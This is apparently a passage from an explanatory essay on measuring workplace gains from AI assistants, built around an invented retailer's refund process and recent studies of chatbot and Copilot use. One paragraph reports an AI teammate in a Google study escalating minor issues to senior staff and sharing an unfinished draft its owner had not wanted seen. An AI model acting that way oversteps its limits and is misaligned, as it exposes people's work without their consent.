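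Unlike a 400-person retailer, the median startup had only four people, who could change how they worked over a weekend and carried most of the firm's context in their heads. The experiment therefore can't show whether knowing where to use AI matters more than recording what staff know, because startups this small hardly need to record it. The retailer can still copy the method easily. Its team leader could spend an afternoon with two or three firms that have already automated their returns and ask which steps they dropped.

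## Changing the work and measuring the gain

Even when an AI assistant answers well, a firm's gain depends on how long people spend checking the answers and whether the firm changes the work around it.

### What the refund assistant saves

Suppose clerks at the invented retailer spend 2 minutes checking each answer the assistant drafts and 12 minutes redoing each wrong one. Before the retailer added any context, the assistant got 62 per cent of requests right. Each month, the clerks spent 67 hours checking answers and 152 hours redoing 760 of them, about 219 hours in total, compared with 400 without an assistant. With the added context, the assistant gets 82 per cent right, as in the with-and-without test, so the clerks redo only 360 answers and the total falls to about 139 hours.

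The context therefore saves 80 hours a month. An engineer spends 40 hours a month maintaining it, so the net saving is 40 hours a month, and the retailer recovers the 800 hours it spent building the context after 20 months. A comparison with having no assistant would shorten that to under four months, but it would credit the engineer with the 181 hours a month that a general assistant saved without her.

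Counting hours makes the project look better than it is, because an engineer's hour costs far more than a clerk's. The 80 hours saved are worth roughly $1,750 a month in wages, but upkeep costs $4,000, so the retailer never recovers the cost of building the system through savings on refunds alone. The quick fixes, such as connecting the database, still pay for themselves because they take only a few days and account for 72 of the 80 hours.

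The result also depends on the checking:

| Assumption | Hours a month at 62% right | Hours a month at 82% right | Saved by the context | Months to recover 800 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A check takes 2 minutes and catches every error | 219 | 139 | 80 | 20 |
| A check takes 6 minutes | 352 | 272 | 80 | 20 |
| A check takes 2 minutes and misses a quarter of errors | 181 | 121 | 60 | 40 |
| The same, and each missed error costs half an hour later | 276 | 166 | 110 | 11 |

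Slower checking doesn't change how much time the added context saves, since clerks check every answer either way, but it uses up much of the time the assistant saves overall. With 6-minute checks and no added context, the retailer would save 48 hours a month instead of 181.

A request takes *c* + 12(1 − *p*) minutes on average, where *c* is the length of a check and *p* the share of answers that are right. This is less than 12 minutes only if *p* is greater than *c*/12. With a 2-minute check, an assistant that is right one time in five saves time. With a 6-minute check, it has to be right more than half the time, and with a 10-minute check even 82 per cent isn't enough. That may be why some engineers would rather write difficult code themselves than check the AI's.

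Context can also speed up checking. If the assistant puts the delivery date and Tom's note about the extra two weeks beside its draft, the clerk doesn't have to look them up. Cutting the check from 6 minutes to 2 would save the retailer 133 hours a month, more than it gained by raising accuracy 20 points.

If a business measures only the hours spent, careless checking looks like a success. Clerks who miss a quarter of the errors spend fewer hours on refunds, but they let through 90 wrong answers a month even with the context, and 190 without it. Those errors later lead to complaints and payments that somebody has to reverse.

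### Where the saved minutes go

Refunds used to take up two and a half clerks' time, and now take 139 hours a month, less than one clerk's 160. But the saving on each request is less than eight minutes, so if every clerk keeps their old share of requests, the retailer pays the same wages and the office is only slightly calmer. To get a measurable gain, the team leader has to put one clerk on refunds and move the rest to other work that is needed, such as a backlog of complaints.

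Danish workers say they do find other uses for the time chatbots save. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, covering 11 occupations where chatbots seemed most useful, including accountancy, customer support and software development. Among chatbot users, 85 per cent reported moving saved time to other tasks in their job, about 30 per cent reported spending longer on the same task, and fewer than 10 per cent reported taking more breaks.

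Humlum and Vestergaard then linked the answers to Danish payroll records up to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT came out. People who used chatbots earned 4 to 9 per cent more than similar colleagues who did not, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT existed. The researchers therefore used a difference-in-differences comparison, which measures how the gap between two groups changes over time. On average, chatbots had no measurable effect on earnings or recorded hours, and the researchers could rule out any effect larger than 2 per cent. The same was true of people who used chatbots daily and of people who said they saved more than an hour a day. Staffing and wage bills changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at other workplaces.

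These results are consistent with a modest gain in output. The researchers had no financial data on firms after 2022, so a clerk who settled more refunds in the same hours for the same pay would appear unaffected, although her employer had gained. In an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) put the average time saving at 3 per cent. If a quarter of that reached people's pay, earnings would rise by about 0.75 per cent, too little for the study to detect. The results are much harder to reconcile with large gains that employers share with their staff. They also date from a time when most people used chatbots for single questions and drafts rather than agents for whole tasks.

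Some of the saved time goes into work that AI creates. Of the new tasks that Danish workers attributed to AI, 35 per cent involved reviewing its output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and 26 per cent involved fitting the tools into the workplace. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, one in ten reported extra work because of chatbots, mostly from monitoring and responding to pupils' use. A firm that measures only the people who use AI will miss the extra work it creates for non-users.

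### Changes that need other people

One refund in the retailer's event log waited 46 hours for the team leader's approval, and an AI assistant that saved the clerk 8 minutes wouldn't shorten that wait. The retailer could shorten it by letting a deputy approve refunds when the team leader is busy, or by raising the clerks' approval limit from $150 to $200, which would have let a clerk refund the $180 boots herself. Neither change needs an engineer, but the team leader has to give up some control and the accounts department has to accept some risk.

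A large experiment with Microsoft 365 Copilot found the same pattern in general office work. Copilot puts a language model inside Outlook, Teams and Word, where it can summarise emails and meetings, draft text and search a person's work files. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of the workers, chosen at random, received Copilot. Microsoft, which employs three of the four researchers, supplied logs of how long people spent in each program.

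Workers with a Copilot licence cut the time they spent on email by 1.3 hours a week, from an average of 11.7. Many hardly used Copilot, so Dillon and colleagues also estimated the saving for people who became regular users (in at least half the weeks) because of the licence. It was 3.6 hours a week, or 31 per cent. The method roughly divides the average saving by the increase in the share of regular users that the licences produced, which works out at about 36 percentage points (1.3 ÷ 0.36 ≈ 3.6). It assumes that lighter users saved nothing, so 3.6 hours is probably a little high.

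Regular Copilot users answered about as many email conversations as before and gained almost four hours a week of email-free time, in blocks of at least half an hour. But they spent as much time in meetings as before, even though people used Copilot most in Teams, and they didn't complete more documents. Nobody measured whether the firms got more done.

Dillon and colleagues give two possible reasons why email changed and meetings did not. Copilot may have made meetings more useful, so that people filled the saved time with more discussion. Alternatively, the reason may be that people can handle their own inbox as they like but need their colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting. The researchers favour the second explanation because the kinds of meeting that people attended barely changed. The median participant had one close colleague with Copilot, so teams had little chance to change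 their habits together. Teams with more licences didn't change much more, but even in those teams only 37 per cent of close colleagues had a licence on average.

Copilot use varied widely between firms. Workers at the least active firm used it in 6 per cent of weeks, and those at the most active in 75 per cent. The firm people worked for explained about 26 per cent of the variation in use, compared with 12 per cent for their earlier work habits. Firms also differed in how their meeting time changed, which the average does not show. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion analysis of 56 of the firms, found that as many had a significant fall in meeting time as had a significant rise.

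This is some evidence against the idea that missing context is the main obstacle. Copilot could read people's emails and documents, which gave it much more organisational context than a general chatbot, yet shared work didn't change. But Dillon and colleagues didn't vary how much context Copilot had, so their experiment can't show how much of the time saved on email depended on that context.

### Employer-led and informal use

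If organisational change matters, workers should gain more from AI when their employer introduces it than when they bring it in themselves. Arntz, Baum and colleagues (2026), in *Low Barriers, High Stakes*, examined this using a representative survey of about 9,800 employees in Germany in the second half of 2024. Sixty-four per cent used AI at work, but only 20 per cent did so often. Only a third of users said their employer had introduced their main AI tool.

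Workers whose employer had introduced the tool used AI more, with 45 per cent using it often, compared with 23 per cent of informal users. They also rated their gains in speed, quantity and quality 0.39 to 0.48 points higher on scales from 0 to 4, where the average user scored about 2. They were about 8 percentage points more likely to have taken training, and more likely to have software that assigned their tasks or judged their performance, though such software was rare.

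The data don't show that training produced the gains. The gap in perceived gains remained when Arntz and colleagues allowed for training, frequency of use and type of tool. It also remained between colleagues at the same workplace, where the differences in training disappeared. The gap may exist because employers' tools connect to the firm's own records, which informal users can't arrange for themselves, or because employers introduce AI for the jobs where it works best. The survey didn't cover connections to company data, and the researchers treat all these results as associations, not effects.

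Danish employers also influence how much their workers use chatbots. Where the employer did nothing, 41 per cent of workers had used a chatbot at work and 7 per cent did so daily. Where it encouraged use, bought a company chatbot and trained people, 93 per cent had used one and 28 per cent did so daily. Humlum and Vestergaard found that encouragement mattered more than training or a company chatbot alone, which were associated with smaller reported gains. They suggest that some employers offer training or a chatbot mainly to prevent misuse. Encouraging use costs employers almost nothing, but earnings and hours stayed flat even at workplaces that did all three.

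### The productivity J-curve

A firm that does the right things may still look less productive at first. Measured productivity dips after a firm adopts a new technology, then rises above its starting point. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called this pattern the productivity J-curve, after the shape of its graph. They argue that the accounts exaggerate the dip because accountants usually treat complementary investment, such as the cost of reorganising work, as a running cost rather than a lasting asset.

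At the retailer, clerks settle 2,000 refund requests a month in 400 hours, or 5 an hour. Suppose an engineer and the clerks spend 1,000 hours over six months building the refund system. If every hour counts equally, the firm uses about 567 hours a month during that time to settle the same 2,000 requests, and its measured productivity falls to about 3.5 an hour. Once the system is running, refunds take 139 hours of clerks' time and 40 hours of upkeep a month, and productivity rises to about 11 an hour.

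Both figures are misleading because they leave out the system itself. The figure of 3.5 doesn't count the working system that the retailer was also producing, and the later figure doesn't count the fact that the system is being used up and will have to be replaced. If the system lasts three years, spreading the 1,000 hours over that time adds 28 hours a month, and productivity is just under 10 an hour. A firm that judged the project on its first six months would cancel it, and one that judged it only on the following year would overrate it.

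McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, tested the idea on US factories, using Census Bureau surveys covering 2017 and 2021 and performance data up to 2022. Factories that used more AI were less productive at first, by about 1.3 per cent for each standard deviation of AI use. Factories that adopted AI also held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff, which suggests that the losses came partly from real disruption on the factory floor and not only from accounting.

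The researchers also tried to isolate the effect of adopting AI by using differences in whether a lack of AI skills had stopped factories from adopting it. This gave an estimated loss of about 44 per cent, which they apply only to factories whose decision depended on those skills. The direction of the result is more believable than its size, because such a large loss is hard to believe for an ordinary factory. A shortage of skills may also go along with other things that affect output.

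Later growth was better. Among younger factories, those that used more AI had about 2 per cent faster growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021. Across firms of all ages, more AI use went with 0.8 per cent growth in employment, while the sector as a whole shrank by 1.5 per cent. But these figures cover only businesses that survived, so any that failed during the dip are missing. The researchers also don't know what year each factory adopted AI, so they can't tell how long the dip lasts.

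Older factories did worst, and about half of their losses were associated with abandoning management practices that had worked well before. The retailer could make the same mistake by dropping the clerks' weekly review of unusual cases once the assistant seems to be handling refunds.

The factories used AI for physical production before language models were common, so their losses may not carry over to a refund desk. The J-curve is also a convenient excuse for early losses, because a project that will never produce a gain looks the same in its early months as one that will.

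### Missing information or unchanged organisation

These studies support the view that unchanged organisation, more than missing information, keeps firms from gaining much from AI.

Mollick (2026), in *The Organizational AI Gap*, reports that executives at companies that have embraced AI keep telling him that a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive, but the company has not. Instead, the teams cause infighting by doing other departments' work. Mollick blames this largely on AI products that suit one person at a time, so a company of 10,000 people has "10,000 private AI accounts". He was writing just after a mathematician working with an AI model had proved the Riemann hypothesis, so a lack of raw ability in AI models hardly explains the problem. But the evidence is anecdotal, and nobody seems to have measured the gains.

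Evans (2026), in *AI, tools and transformation*, argues that most people don't naturally think about how they could do their job differently, so giving everyone a tool that can build other tools won't change how a company works. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Position*, put a similar argument into an economic model. They multiply the benefit a firm could get from its AI experts by two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how well its hierarchy lets experts and users work together and one for its incentives. If both are 0.5, the firm gets a quarter of the benefit, and raising only one of them to 1 still leaves it with half. They don't measure either number in real firms, so the model doesn't test the argument.

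The two explanations overlap more than this debate suggests. Mollick describes a study in which Google researchers placed an AI teammate on more than 20 teams for five months. It got a lot of work done, but it also took minor problems to senior people, and when someone asked how a poster was coming along, it posted a link to an unfinished draft that the owner hadn't wanted anyone to see. Mollick treats this as a problem of how AI fits into groups, but unwritten facts about who may see a draft and which problems to raise with whom are also part of an organisation's context.

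Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give the broadest statement of the organisational view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast that transformation happens. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. Kapoor et al. want researchers to ask how trials could become faster, just as the retailer can ask why a $180 refund needs a team leader. Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compared AI with electricity and the internet.

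The strongest reply is that AI may remove the organisation rather than depend on it to change. *AI is not a normal technology*, a blog post by theahura (2026), argues that the dispute depends on whether AI can learn to do everything people do. Developers can pay people to record any kind of work and train the next model on the recordings, so theahura has yet to hear a reason why it couldn't, even when the task is managing other AIs. If that is right, a new shop could open with no clerks, team leader or approval queue, and take customers from the old one. This fits the evidence that young factories fared better with AI than old ones, and that Mollick's small teams already do the work of whole departments.

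Kapoor and colleagues answer that AI has improved much faster on tasks where success is easy to verify than on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) also concedes that the view holds only until some discontinuity, such as AI that builds its own successors. The reply could therefore be right over ten years and still be a poor guide to the retailer's next two. A stronger model can draft better refunds, but it can't approve them until a manager lets it. The training method in the reply also depends on people agreeing to have their work recorded, which Meta's employees resisted.

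### Measuring the gain

Surveys that ask executives to look back over three years can't settle this for a particular firm, and the retailer's saving on refunds is too small to show in its accounts. Asking staff how much time they save isn't much better, since the Danish workers who reported large savings had no more to show for it in their pay. Measuring each clerk separately would miss work that AI pushes onto others. The retailer should therefore measure the whole refund process:

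- the hours that everyone spends on refunds, including checking, redoing and upkeep
- the days from a customer's request to her money
- the mistakes that surface later, such as complaints and reversed payments
- what the clerks did with the time they saved, for example the number of complaints they answered

Measuring the gain also requires a comparison group. Suppose the time per refund fell from 12 minutes to 7 after the shop introduced the assistant, while the time per exchange, which didn't involve the assistant, fell from 12 to 11 because the shop had sped up its order screen. The assistant would then account for 4 of the 5 minutes saved on each refund. The Danish study used the same method on a larger scale. It works only if the times for refunds and exchanges would have changed by the same amount without the assistant.

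A lottery is safer. Software can assign each incoming request at random, and because the retailer can randomise two things at once, it can test both explanations in the same month. Half the requests go to the assistant with the added context and half to the assistant without it. Separately, half of those that need approval go to the team leader and half to a deputy who answers within half a day. Suppose that three requests in ten need approval, as in the event log, and wait two days for the team leader, but that clear written rules cut this to two in ten. The results might be:

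| | Team leader approves | Deputy approves |
|---|---|---|
| Without added context | 6.6 minutes of clerks' time, 0.6 days' wait | 6.6 minutes, 0.15 days |
| With added context | 4.2 minutes, 0.4 days | 4.2 minutes, 0.1 days |

In this example, the context cuts the clerks' time by more than a third and the average wait by a third. The deputy cuts the average wait by three-quarters but doesn't affect the clerks' time. Missing information would be the main obstacle to saving labour, and the approval rule the main obstacle to paying customers quickly.

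When requests are randomised, the same clerks handle all of them and may learn from the assistant's better drafts how to deal with the rest, which would make the context look less useful than it is. A chain with 60 shops could avoid this by randomising whole shops, which would also let the staff of each shop change their habits together. Most participants in the Copilot experiment couldn't do that. The retailer has only one refund team, so it could switch the context on and off in alternate fortnights and check whether the result is similar to the one from randomising requests.

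How long the test should run depends on the measure. If the time per request typically varies by 8 minutes either way, a month with 1,000 requests in each half would show the 2.4-minute difference clearly, because chance alone would usually move it by only about 0.4 minutes. Customer loyalty takes much longer to measure. If 40 per cent of customers order again within six months, chance alone would typically move the difference between the halves by about 2 points after one month's requests and 0.9 points after six months' requests. To detect a rise of 2 points, the retailer would have to run the test for six months and then wait another six to see which customers ordered again.

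Early results can also mislead because enthusiasm fades. In the Copilot experiment, the share of workers using the tool each week peaked at 55 per cent when they first got access and settled at around 37 per cent by the last two months. The retailer should record at least three months of refunds before the test starts and avoid judging the result on the weeks after Christmas, when returns are unusual. After the test ends, it should keep handling a small random group of requests without the context.

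The retailer should also write down beforehand what result would make it stop, so that nobody can keep blaming poor results on the J-curve. The context has to save more than the 40 hours a month that its upkeep takes. If clerks still spend more than 179 hours a month on refunds six months after the system goes live, the context isn't saving enough, and the retailer should keep the quick fixes and move the engineer to other work.
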